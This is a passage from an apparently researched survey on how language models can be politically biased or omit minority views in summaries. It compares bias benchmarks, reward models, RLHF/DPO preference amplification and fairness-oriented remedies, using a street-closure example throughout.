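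Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test compares a model's answers to pairs of similar requests from opposing perspectives, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' health policy and for the Republicans'. A model fails a pair if, for example, it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,350 pairs.

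| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison wasn't completely equal, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which call for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic warns that such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

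Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs when both acted as graders, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. But graders can agree and still miss a fault. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was neutral and seemed helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

Anthropic measures even-handedness separately from whether an answer mentions opposing views. A model can therefore get a high score for even-handedness by writing one-sided essays, as long as it writes equally good ones for each side. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, but only in 46% of its answers.

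### What the US government requires

The US government enforces its definition through contracts. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May putting the rules into practice.

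The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

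The rules set no benchmark or passing score. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, and the rules give pairs of political prompts as an example. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract.

These documents can show what a developer meant to do, which matters because the neutrality principle refers to intention. They show much less about whether a particular answer leaves out a view. A model might lean one way because of its training data, without anyone intending it. The rules don't make clear whether that would be a breach.

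### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan, Kim and colleagues (May 2026) argued in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that some bias is visible only when someone compares answers. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it defensible.

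Their test has 50 pairs of people and ideas from opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. A model has to argue both for and against each. The test produces two scores:

- Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric. A judge model compares them using a list of 38 techniques, such as quoting only the facts that suit one side.
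- Helpfulness Consistency measures whether the answers do what the user asked. A judge model grades each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the researchers average the grades.

The second score doesn't measure consistency, despite its name. If the three grades count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that always helps one side and never the other scores 50%, the same as a model that gives both sides partial help.

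The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to do better on both. For each topic in the sentiment training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one. Gemini then judged where each of Qwen's answers fell between the two, and answers at the midpoint earned the highest reward. To stop Qwen from earning rewards by hedging, the researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score. On other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

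Training on about 1,000 prompts raised Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The training used the same list of techniques as the test, which probably helped, although a different model did the final judging. On Anthropic's paired test, which the researchers hadn't designed, training raised the model's score from 82% to 98%.

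The fairness of the midpoint depends on the two answers that define it. If Gemini wrote a mild left-leaning answer and an extreme right-leaning one, the midpoint would lean right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that the midpoint may not be what most people would agree on. Pairing has a similar weakness. If the evidence against one of two politicians is much stronger, criticising both equally would be false balance.

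### One answer under each definition

Suppose a user asks whether a town should close a street to cars. The model writes three sentences about safety and cleaner air and one about some drivers who would miss the shortcut, then recommends closing the street.

| Standard | What would count as a fault |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Deliveries, buses, disabled access and ambulances are missing |
| Validity | The point about the shortcut, if nobody on the reference list makes it |
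| OpenAI | One side gets more emphasis, and the model gives its own opinion |
| Anthropic's paired test | Nothing in this answer alone; a worse answer to the same request from an opponent of the closure would be a fault |
| US procurement rules | A false or overconfident claim about safety, or a preference for closures that the developer deliberately built in |
| Phan and colleagues | Different rhetoric in the answer to a matching question, or a failure to do what the user asked |

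The definitions differ widely in how they treat a model that states its own opinion. OpenAI's test directly penalises this. Anthropic's guidelines also discourage unsolicited political opinions, but its even-handedness score might not detect one. Stating an opinion doesn't affect coverage or validity, as long as the answer includes the right views.

If the model lists all six viewpoints and gives no opinion, its coverage and validity are both 1, and its answer meets the needs of someone who wants to understand the debate. But if the user had asked for a speech in favour of the closure, the same answer would be unhelpful by Phan and colleagues' measure, because it presents both sides instead of making the case. A one-sided speech would have low coverage but would be acceptable under OpenAI's definition, because the user asked for one side. It would also pass Anthropic's test if the model wrote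 an equally good speech for the shopkeepers.

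## How training rewards favour majority views

Training on rewards can teach a model to leave minority views out of its summaries, even if nobody intends this. Automatic scores may not penalise omissions, and human judges may not notice them. A reward model gives an answer a single score even when people disagree about it, and training on that score can make the model choose the more popular answer far more often than people do. The mathematics of how training combines and exaggerates preferences is solid, but there is much less evidence that it explains why real summaries leave out minority views.

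### Scores that ignore omissions

Suppose a council official writes this reference summary: "Most residents support the closure because it would make the street safer and the air cleaner. Two residents worry that ambulances might arrive late." One program copies only the first sentence. Another writes, "People mostly back the plan for reasons of safety and pollution, but a couple fear slower emergency vehicles." The version of ROUGE that counts single shared words gives the first program 0.80 out of 1, because it repeats 16 of the 24 words and adds no others. The second program includes both views but scores about 0.10, because it shares only "the" and "and" with the reference. Training a program on these scores would teach it to leave out the minority's concern about ambulances.

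Fluency scores don't help, since the first sentence is grammatical by itself. General similarity measures can fail too. In Cunningham and colleagues' doughnut debate, BERTScore was higher for the summary that left out Ringo than for an accurate paraphrase.

Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* that existing summarisers exaggerated the dominant opinion in Amazon reviews. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence was positive, then averaged the results to get a polarity score between 0 and 1. The reviews of one pair of hiking boots scored 0.72. A summariser they had trained to imitate human-written summaries produced a summary that contained only praise and scored 0.98.

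That summariser had not yet trained on rewards, so they can't have caused this exaggeration. CopyCat, an older program, learned by generating reviews, and its summaries were the furthest from the reviews' polarity. Lei and colleagues suggest that programs trained on mostly positive reviews develop a bias towards praise. They also write that people consciously keep the polarity of the input when they summarise. But the human summaries they used came from professional review sites and had separate sections for good and bad points, so the writers may have mentioned drawbacks because the format required it.

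To correct the exaggeration, Lei and colleagues trained their summariser further on a reward with three parts:

- Polarity: the difference between the polarity scores of the summary and the input, counted as a penalty, with a weight of 1.
- Content: a model's estimate of how similar the summary is to the input in meaning, with a weight of 0.5.
- Fluency: a classifier's estimate of the probability that the summary is grammatical, with a weight of 0.2.

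If the classifier scores every sentence for the street closure 1 and every sentence against it 0, the 100 comments average 0.7. A summary that gives only the supporters' case scores 1, so its penalty is 0.3. Summary A has seven sentences in favour and three against, so it scores 0.7 and has no penalty. Adding a sentence about ambulances would lower its score to 7/11, or 0.64, and create a penalty of 0.06. The polarity reward therefore helps keep the smaller side represented but can penalise adding a rare viewpoint from that side. Ten lukewarm sentences that each scored 0.7 would also avoid any penalty, although they might not describe anyone's opinion.

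The researchers added the rewards one at a time. The table shows how far the polarity of the summaries typically was from that of the reviews, measured by root mean squared error, which gives large gaps extra weight. It also shows the summaries' word overlap with human summaries.

| Rewards used | Polarity distance | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 29.2 |
| Polarity | 0.155 | 25.2 |
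| Polarity and content | 0.184 | 28.1 |
| Polarity, content and fluency | 0.182 | 28.4 |

Adding the content reward undid about half of the improvement in polarity. This fits the idea that rewarding general similarity favours the majority, since a summary of mostly positive reviews can resemble them closely without mentioning a complaint. But adding any second reward might have weakened the first. Adding the fluency reward changed almost nothing, but Lei and colleagues never trained a summariser on fluency alone, so their experiment can't show whether rewarding fluency makes summaries more one-sided.

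The full reward also reduced the distance on political news, from 0.216 to 0.183, with almost no loss of word overlap. Each of those summaries covered three articles with different political stances, so the result shows a closer match in slant more than protection for a minority. The researchers also used the same kind of classifier to reward the summaries and to score them. As a partial check on the review summaries, four language-processing specialists rated the gap in polarity at 0.45 before the reward training and 0.35 after it, where 0 is a perfect match.

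### Judges who cannot see what is missing

Chatbot developers rely more on human judgement than on word overlap, but a judge who hasn't read the 100 comments can't know that a summary omits the point about ambulances. Comparing two summaries helps only if one of them mentions ambulances, and even then the judge can't tell whether residents raised the point or the model invented it.

Researchers don't always show judges the sources. For *MeanSum* (2018), an early program for summarising reviews, workers saw the eight original reviews when they rated a summary's content but not when they rated its fluency. This is sensible as long as nobody treats the fluency ratings as a measure of overall quality. If all 100 residents rated how well a summary represented them, as the judges in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* did, two of them would probably notice that it left out the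 ambulances.

Judges may not use the source even when they have it. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, compared four ways for people to evaluate summaries of news and dialogue. When judges had the original article, their ratings still closely matched how much people liked the summaries regardless of the article, and people tended to like longer summaries. The ratings had almost no correlation with results from judges who checked summaries against a human-written reference. A preference for length could even help small minorities, because a longer summary has more room for their views.

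Judges also overlook errors they could find by checking. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers gave overall scores to 900 texts, including news summaries and product descriptions, while another group marked ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less.

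Hosking and colleagues then secretly instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the results themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors and misrepresentations, and missed more in assertive texts. Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores (0.68), although the researchers can't say which causes the other. "Residents want a safer street" sounds more assertive than "most residents want a safer street, but some fear delays", so judges who favour assertive writing might prefer the summary without the objection.

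That is an inference, because omission was not among the ten types of error. An omission should be harder to notice than a false statement, which a judge can at least see and question. Researchers could test this directly by showing people pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they mention a minority view, and letting half of the participants read the comments first.

### One score for people who disagree

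Even perfectly informed judges can want different things. Suppose 70% of them prefer a one-sided summary of the street debate, and 30% prefer one that includes the objections. Standard reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If *d* is the score of the one-sided summary minus the score of the other, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the one-sided summary is

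*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

Training adjusts *d* to make the judges' actual choices as likely as possible, which means maximising

0.7 × ln(*P*) + 0.3 × ln(1 − *P*).

This expression is highest when *P* equals 0.7. Since *d* is the natural logarithm of the odds of preferring the one-sided summary, *d* is then ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The reward model therefore captures the proportion of judges on each side, but not which judges they were. The gap is 0.85 if 70 judges always prefer the one-sided summary and 30 never do. It is also 0.85 if all 100 are nearly indifferent and each picks the one-sided summary 70% of the time. Producing the one-sided summary consistently gives 30 people a summary they don't want in the first case, but matters little to anyone in the second.

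Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a single reward serves an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets an answer that is unsuitable in all three. She also writes that a reward model trained on combined preferences can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. The formula above doesn't support this, since an even split gives a gap of 0 and near-unanimity gives a very large one. However, the formula can't distinguish an even split from universal indifference, which also gives a gap of 0.

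Her position paper reports no experiment. It proposes a model that adapts to each user, which suits differences in style better than public summaries. If each councillor received a version adapted to their own preferences, they would be debating different documents. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF instead take account of separate groups of judges.

How much the lost information matters depends on why judges disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that judges disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of preferences about chatbot answers. It adds that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. Averaging is a good way to remove random error, but it also removes lasting differences in values.

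### How training exaggerates a preference

A reward gap of 0.85 still represents a 70/30 split. The exaggeration comes when developers use the reward to train the language model. The model earns the reward for each answer but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, and a number called *β* sets the weight of the penalty. After perfect training, the probability of an answer is proportional to

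starting probability × e^(reward/*β*).

If the model starts out equally likely to write either summary, its odds of writing the one-sided one after training are e^(0.85/*β*), or (0.7/0.3)^(1/*β*), where *β* is the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, the odds are 7 to 3, and the model writes the one-sided summary 70% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are about 4,784 to 1, and the model writes it 99.98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues derive this result and report that developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1.

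The table shows how often a model that started with even odds would give the more popular of two answers.

| Judges who prefer it | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Slocum and colleagues blame the form of the penalty, but removing the penalty would make the problem worse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with no penalty would always give the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of judges preferred it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the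 standard name for training on a reward model.) The penalty limits the exaggeration, but not enough at the usual weights.

These figures describe a perfectly trained model. Real training often stops early, which reduces the effect, and reward models make mistakes. Still, trained models do tend to favour majority views, as predicted. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often gave more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion.

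### When the starting model is lopsided

Raising the penalty weight to 1 isn't a reliable solution, because the model then keeps more of its original behaviour. For example, if the model writes the one-sided summary 99% of the time before training, and 30% of judges prefer that summary, then training with a weight of 1 makes the odds of writing it 99 × (0.3/0.7), or about 42 to 1. The model still omits the objections 98% of the time, although 70% of judges wanted them.

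Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme version of this, in which minority preferences almost disappear from a model's answers. As the example shows, majority preferences can disappear too. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can make the trained model produce it.

They looked for collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared their probabilities under the starting model. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

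This doesn't show that either model had stopped expressing an opinion. A model generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of those pieces, so a longer answer is usually much less probable than a shorter one. If each extra word halves the probability, 20 extra words make an answer about a million times less likely. Two summaries could both mention the ambulances and still differ this much in probability. Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a possible cause of the difference. To find out whether an opinion had disappeared, they would need to add up the probabilities of all the ways to express it.

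### Two remedies

Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the usual penalty into two parts. One part rewards variety, and the other keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. In the usual method, both have the same weight, *β*. In the new method, variety has its own weight, *α*, and the odds after perfect training are

(starting odds)^(*β*/*α*) × (odds among the judges)^(1/*α*).

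The next table applies this to the lopsided starting model, when 30% of judges prefer the one-sided summary.

| Method | How often the model writes the one-sided summary |
|---|---|
| Usual method, *β* = 1 | 98% |
| Usual method, *β* = 0.1 | 2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, *α* = 1, *β* = 0.1 | 40% |

The usual method either preserves the starting model's bias or greatly exaggerates the judges' preference. Soft Preference Learning comes much closer to the judges' 30%.

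Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B, a small open model. It gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature, a common way to get more varied answers by making the choice of each word more random. This held for all nine combinations of measures they tried. In the two-sentence stories about a doctor that they print as examples, both from the DPO model feature a Dr Amelia, while those from the Soft Preference Learning model feature doctors called Alanna and Emma Hughes.

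More variety eventually lowered quality. Results were best at settings between the usual method and full proportionality, perhaps because a model that reproduces every disagreement among judges also reproduces their mistakes. On school mathematics problems, DPO did better on easy and medium ones, while Soft Preference Learning did better on hard ones when the model could make many attempts. It solved 58% of the hard problems within 128 tries, compared with 49% for DPO.

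Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty for departing from the starting model with a reward for varied answers. In theory, the model then gives each answer exactly as often as the reward model's scores imply, but in practice it sometimes wrote nonsense, including one answer that repeated "thank" over and over. Most possible texts are meaningless, and a reward model trained on sensible answers can't score them reliably.

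They therefore limited the variety reward to text that the starting model considered reasonably probable. This brought the models' preferences 29% closer to the reward model's for Llama and 41% closer for OPT. These are among the better results from several settings, and with a *β* of 0.1, Llama improved by at most 13%. The new models' text was also less predictable, which usually indicates lower quality, and their answers were generally less diverse by the researchers' own measure. Matching a reward model more closely doesn't guarantee more varied answers, and it represents people better only if the reward model does.

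### Discarding answers that most people accept

Training a model to give one best answer can also discard answers that most people would accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963, so a person could reasonably accept an answer based on either date.

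One study gave 20 Malaysians questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Language models gave three answers to each of 107 questions, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers, so choosing a single winner would discard answers that most people found acceptable. One such answer, about using Malay in a private company, explained the tension between national identity and business practice. Two of the three people accepted it, but all three accepted a more practical answer.

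The 79% figure is weak evidence that people had coherent reasons for accepting different answers, because generous judging is enough to explain it. People marked 65% of all answers as acceptable. If each judgement had been an independent random draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The finding still matters for training, because judges are usually asked to pick the better of two answers, which produces a winner even when they would accept both.

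Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and training with a real one might discard less than they suppose. On 44 of the 107 questions, at least two answers tied for first place. A reward model that scored tied answers equally would not push training towards either. Training would still tend to discard answers with slightly less approval than another, since a low penalty weight turns small differences into large ones.

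### From whole answers to the contents of a summary

All these theorems concern how often a model gives one complete answer instead of another. To apply them to summaries, we need to know which summaries people prefer, which can differ from their opinions on the subject. A resident who supports the street closure may still want the summary to include the objections. If 70% of judges prefer a summary with the objections, then by the same calculation the model includes them 99.98% of the time.

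Suppose the 100 residents compare Summary A with a version that replaces one of its four sentences about safety with a sentence about ambulances. If they care only about their own points, the 40 who raised safety prefer the original and the two who raised ambulances prefer the new version. The other 58 choose at random and split evenly. The original wins by 69 to 31, and a model that started with even odds of writing either version and was trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 would write the original 99.97% of the time. The model would almost never mention ambulances, even though nobody objected to including them.

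But the 58 might prefer a summary they learn something new from. If at least 49 of them chose the new version, it would have a majority. If all 58 chose it, it would win by 60 to 40, and the model would mention the ambulances 98% of the time. How training affects a small minority can therefore depend mostly on people who have no stake in its concern.

There is little evidence about what judges prefer when they haven't read the comments being summarised. In Shandilya and colleagues' small experiment, most readers called lopsided election summaries unfair, but they had read the original tweets first. Judges who haven't may value completeness just as much but be unable to tell whether a summary is complete.

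The remedies also add variety across answers rather than within each one, so they can leave each reader with only one view, as distributional pluralism can. Even if a model exactly matched the judges' 70/30 split, a council that asked for one summary would have a 70% chance of reading no objections.

In one example, Slocum and colleagues asked models to respond to the statement that class divides people more than nationality does. The DPO model discussed both class and nationality. The Soft Preference Learning model argued only for class, citing a barely intelligible quotation that it attributed to the writer Frantz Fanon. Across 60 political statements, Soft Preference Learning produced a wider range of positions than DPO, but someone who read only its answer about class would have learned less about the disagreement than someone who read DPO's.

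Comparisons of existing models don't show whether reward training makes summaries more one-sided. Lei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained on human feedback, with a summariser trained only to imitate human summaries. GPT-4 matched the polarity of product reviews more closely than that summariser, with a distance of 0.201 compared with 0.215, but did worse on political news, at 0.263 compared with 0.216. GPT-3.5 did worse on both. Its summary of the hiking boot reviews, for example, was too negative, scoring 0.56 when the reviews scored 0.72. The models also differ in size and training data, so a better test would have one model summarise the same comments before and after reward training, and count the viewpoints that disappeared.

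## Instructions, procedures and rewards that protect minority views

If training pushes a model towards majority views, a user can counter this with better instructions, and a developer can change how the model summarises or what it is rewarded for in training. These corrections serve different standards of fairness. For example, a correction that gives opponents of the street closure their 30% of the text may still leave out the two residents' worry about ambulances.

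### Counting before writing

Huang and colleagues' *REFER* uses a prompt meant to give each view a proportional share of the summary. The prompt draws on psychology research showing that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about a probability of 30%. It tells the model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. With the street comments, the model would count 70 for and 30 against before writing the summary.

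The researchers tried this on 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. The two sides were equal in a third of the sets, and one side had about 75% of the reviews or tweets in the rest. Counting alone helped little, and GPT-4o's rate of unfair summaries on reviews rose slightly, from 55.4% to 56.7%. Counting worked better when combined with another instruction, such as to be fair or to think step by step. The table shows the share of unfair review summaries when the models thought step by step, with and without counting.

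| Model | Step by step | Step by step, with counting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.2% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 56.7% |

The instruction didn't help the smallest model, perhaps because the model didn't follow it. In one example, Llama 70B's summary begins with the count, four positive reviews and four negative, while Llama 8B's omits the count and says the product "has mixed reviews". A more elaborate version, in which four copies of a model summarise, count, judge and edit, had mixed results.

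On political tweets, nearly every model had an unfair rate of about 66.7% with or without counting, which matches the share of sets in which one side dominated. The models may therefore have failed almost every lopsided set and passed almost every even one. This would happen if they gave each side half the text regardless of the input, which would produce an average error rate of 8.3%, close to GPT-4o's 8.65%. It could also happen if the scoring method, BARTScore, is poor at identifying which side's words a summary reflects. But giving the models the true counts produced the fairest summaries, so BARTScore can detect at least some differences between summaries.

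Huang and colleagues measured the fairness of the summaries but not their quality, which a related experiment suggests can suffer. Li and colleagues prompted three small models to follow the distribution of opinion in the input. Gemma 2's summaries then received much lower scores from a judge model for fluency, relevance and accuracy, and Llama 3.1's received somewhat lower ones. Mistral's scores hardly changed for fluency and fell slightly for relevance and accuracy.

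### Settling the positions first

A model that summarises 100 comments in one go has to decide what people think while also finding the words. Aghaebe and colleagues separated the two jobs, because they wanted summaries to keep disagreement visible. They tested their method on 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each:

1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film, such as plot, script and pacing.
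2. A program considers every possible combination of good and bad verdicts on the seven aspects, and picks the one that disagrees least with all the critics taken together.
3. A language model turns each verdict into a sentence and the sentences into a paragraph.

They describe the second step as a compromise, in contrast to majority voting, but their formula is a majority vote when critics simply like or dislike an aspect. If 60 critics like the pacing and 40 don't, a verdict of good conflicts with 40 critics and a verdict of bad conflicts with 60, so the program chooses good. Only an exact tie produces a mixed verdict. If the council ran the street comments through this program with "the closure" as an aspect, the program would record a good verdict, and the 30 opponents' view would be lost before the language model started writing.

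The merged summaries keep only the contrast between different aspects of a film. Those of *The Words*, a drama about plagiarism, praise the acting and visuals but criticise the plot and pacing, and critics could all have agreed on those points.

This may explain an odd pattern in the results. GPT-4.1 rated how clearly each summary showed disagreement among critics, on a scale up to 10. For comparison, the same models also wrote summaries directly from the reviews.

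| Model | Written directly from the reviews | Written from merged verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The Llama models improved greatly, but from a low base. In the printed example, both had produced code or instructions instead of a summary. GPT-5 got worse. It could already report who disagreed about what, and the merged verdicts left that information out. Its summaries also became less similar to the ones the review site's staff wrote, as did those of both Qwen models.

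Extracting positions first doesn't require merging them this way. The staged summaries of European Parliament debates also begin with extraction, but they pass on notes of each speaker's position. A program could likewise pass on "pacing: 60 liked it, 40 didn't" and leave the model to report the split.

### Quotas for copied comments

Programs that summarize by copying comments can guarantee each group a share of the summary. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues built two such programs for tweets in different dialects, and both enforce fixed shares for two groups. The groups were always the same size in their tests, so equal and proportional shares were the same.

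FairExtract first pairs each tweet from one group with a tweet of similar meaning from the other. It then picks one tweet to represent each pair and clusters these representatives by content. For a six-tweet summary, it makes three clusters and takes the most central pair from each.

When the groups are unequal in size, each bundle must contain both in their exact ratio. For the street comments, that means seven supporters and three opponents, so the shortest summary has ten comments. If one supporter changed sides, the split would be 69 to 31, which can't be reduced to smaller whole numbers, so a single bundle would contain all 100 comments. A practical version would have to accept approximate shares.

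FairGPT prompts GPT-3.5 to choose three tweets from each group. The model sometimes copies only part of a tweet, so FairGPT finds the closest original and restores the full text. It then checks that each choice shares at least half its content with a real tweet and that the groups are equally represented. If either check fails, it repeats the prompt. Summaries took 1.6 repetitions on average, and none needed more than ten.

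The table compares the programs with both GPT-3.5 without a quota and a random choice of three tweets from each group. Balance is 1 when the groups are equally represented, and SUPERT estimates how well a summary captures the content of its sources.

| Method | Balance | SUPERT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without a quota | 0.70 | 0.668 |
| FairGPT | 1.00 | 0.644 |
| FairExtract | 1.00 | 0.530 |
| Random choice with a quota | 1.00 | 0.526 |

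A balance of 0.70 corresponds roughly to four tweets from one group and two from the other. FairGPT corrected this imbalance. Its SUPERT score fell slightly, but it improved on one of the other four quality measures. The rules guarantee the perfect balance scores, so these aren't findings about the programs. FairExtract's elaborate procedure barely improved on random choice by this measure. A quota for dialects doesn't guarantee a range of opinions.

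### Learning from fairer and less fair summaries

Li and colleagues' training method, FairPO, aims to improve coverage of viewpoints by using both of their measures. Equal Coverage assesses balance within a single summary, and Coverage Parity assesses whether many summaries lean the same way.

For training, they created pairs of summaries of the same documents, one clearly fairer than the other, by removing some of the input. Suppose a model's summary of the 100 comments overrepresents supporters. The program removes ten supporters' comments at random and has the model summarise the remaining 90. It then restores those comments, removes ten opponents' comments and has the model summarise again. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score on the full set becomes the preferred example, and the one with the worst score becomes the rejected one.

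The model then learns from these pairs through a variant of direct preference optimisation that tracks which groups the model has recently under-represented across different sets of documents. Preferred summaries that cover those groups well get extra weight, which should correct a consistent bias.

The researchers trained three small models on product reviews and two kinds of political tweets. The table shows averages over all three datasets, and lower values are fairer.

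| Model | Equal Coverage before | After | Coverage Parity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

Coverage Parity improved far more than Equal Coverage. Ordinary preference optimisation, using the fairest and least fair of three summaries of the unaltered input, achieved about two-thirds of the Equal Coverage gain for each model. The input alterations and the weighting matter more for reducing consistent lean. Reward training of the kind used in *Polarity Calibration* hardly changed Llama's scores.

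Unlike the prompt, the training didn't reduce quality. A judge model picked the trained models' summaries slightly more often than the original models' for fluency, relevance and accuracy. People who compared 30 pairs of review summaries judged FairPO's fairer in 18 pairs and ordinary preference optimisation's fairer in 9. But they were told to judge fairness by coverage, as in the researchers' earlier human check, so this result has the same weakness.

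The method handles very small groups poorly. It removes comments only from groups that make up more than 10% of the input, because otherwise a group might disappear. If the groups were the six viewpoints, the program could remove comments about safety, cleaner air or deliveries, but never those about buses, disabled access or ambulances. The last three viewpoints would still affect the fairness score, but the model would get no examples designed to contrast good and bad coverage of them.

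### Rewarding distinct perspectives

For questions that come without comments, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a model to set out a range of reasonable positions without being asked. Their training data pairs social situations with at least five perspectives on each. The model lists its own perspectives, then writes a summary of them. Its reward has three parts:

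- coverage, the fraction of reference perspectives that the list matches, with a weight of 1.5;
- uniqueness, the fraction of the listed perspectives that are distinct, with a weight of 0.3;
- up to 0.2 for following the required format.

A similarity model matches listed perspectives to reference perspectives. A pair counts only if each is the other's closest counterpart, and each perspective can be matched only once, so three sentences about safety are not credited as three viewpoints.

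Suppose the six street viewpoints are the references, and a model lists safety, cleaner air, deliveries, buses and then safety again in different words. Its coverage is 4/6 and its uniqueness is 4/5, so it earns 1.00 + 0.24 = 1.24 before the format points. Replacing the repeat with the ambulance viewpoint would earn 1.25 + 0.30 = 1.55. The ambulance viewpoint counts as much as safety, however few people hold it. The actual training awards these points in steps.

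Without the small weight on uniqueness, the model's answers kept getting longer, repeating points to match more references. When uniqueness had the same weight as coverage, the model repeated itself even less but covered fewer perspectives. Its coverage score on situations with five references fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

Training raised the average coverage score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 21.0 to 47.2. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2, even when explicitly asked for several perspectives. On Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with a language model as judge, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 0.441 to the trained Qwen's 0.428. Training still helped there, since Qwen had scored 0.337 when simply asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4 also rated the trained model's answers as more helpful and clearer overall.

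One weakness is the references. A language model wrote the original perspectives and people reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these perspectives may favour majority values. If the references leave out wheelchair users, for example, the trained model gets no reward for mentioning them. The reward also doesn't depend on how well supported each perspective is, so it could encourage false balance on factual questions.

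### Why a shared reward fits the minority worse

The next correction changes whose preferences the reward represents. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the fact that a single reward model learns an average of groups' preferences, weighted by their size. Suppose supporters of the closure prefer Summary A to Summary B 90% of the time and opponents do so 20% of the time. With 70 supporters and 30 opponents, the reward model learns

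0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

This is 0.21 from the supporters' true figure and 0.49 from the opponents'. The errors are in the ratio 3 to 7, the reverse of the groups' sizes.

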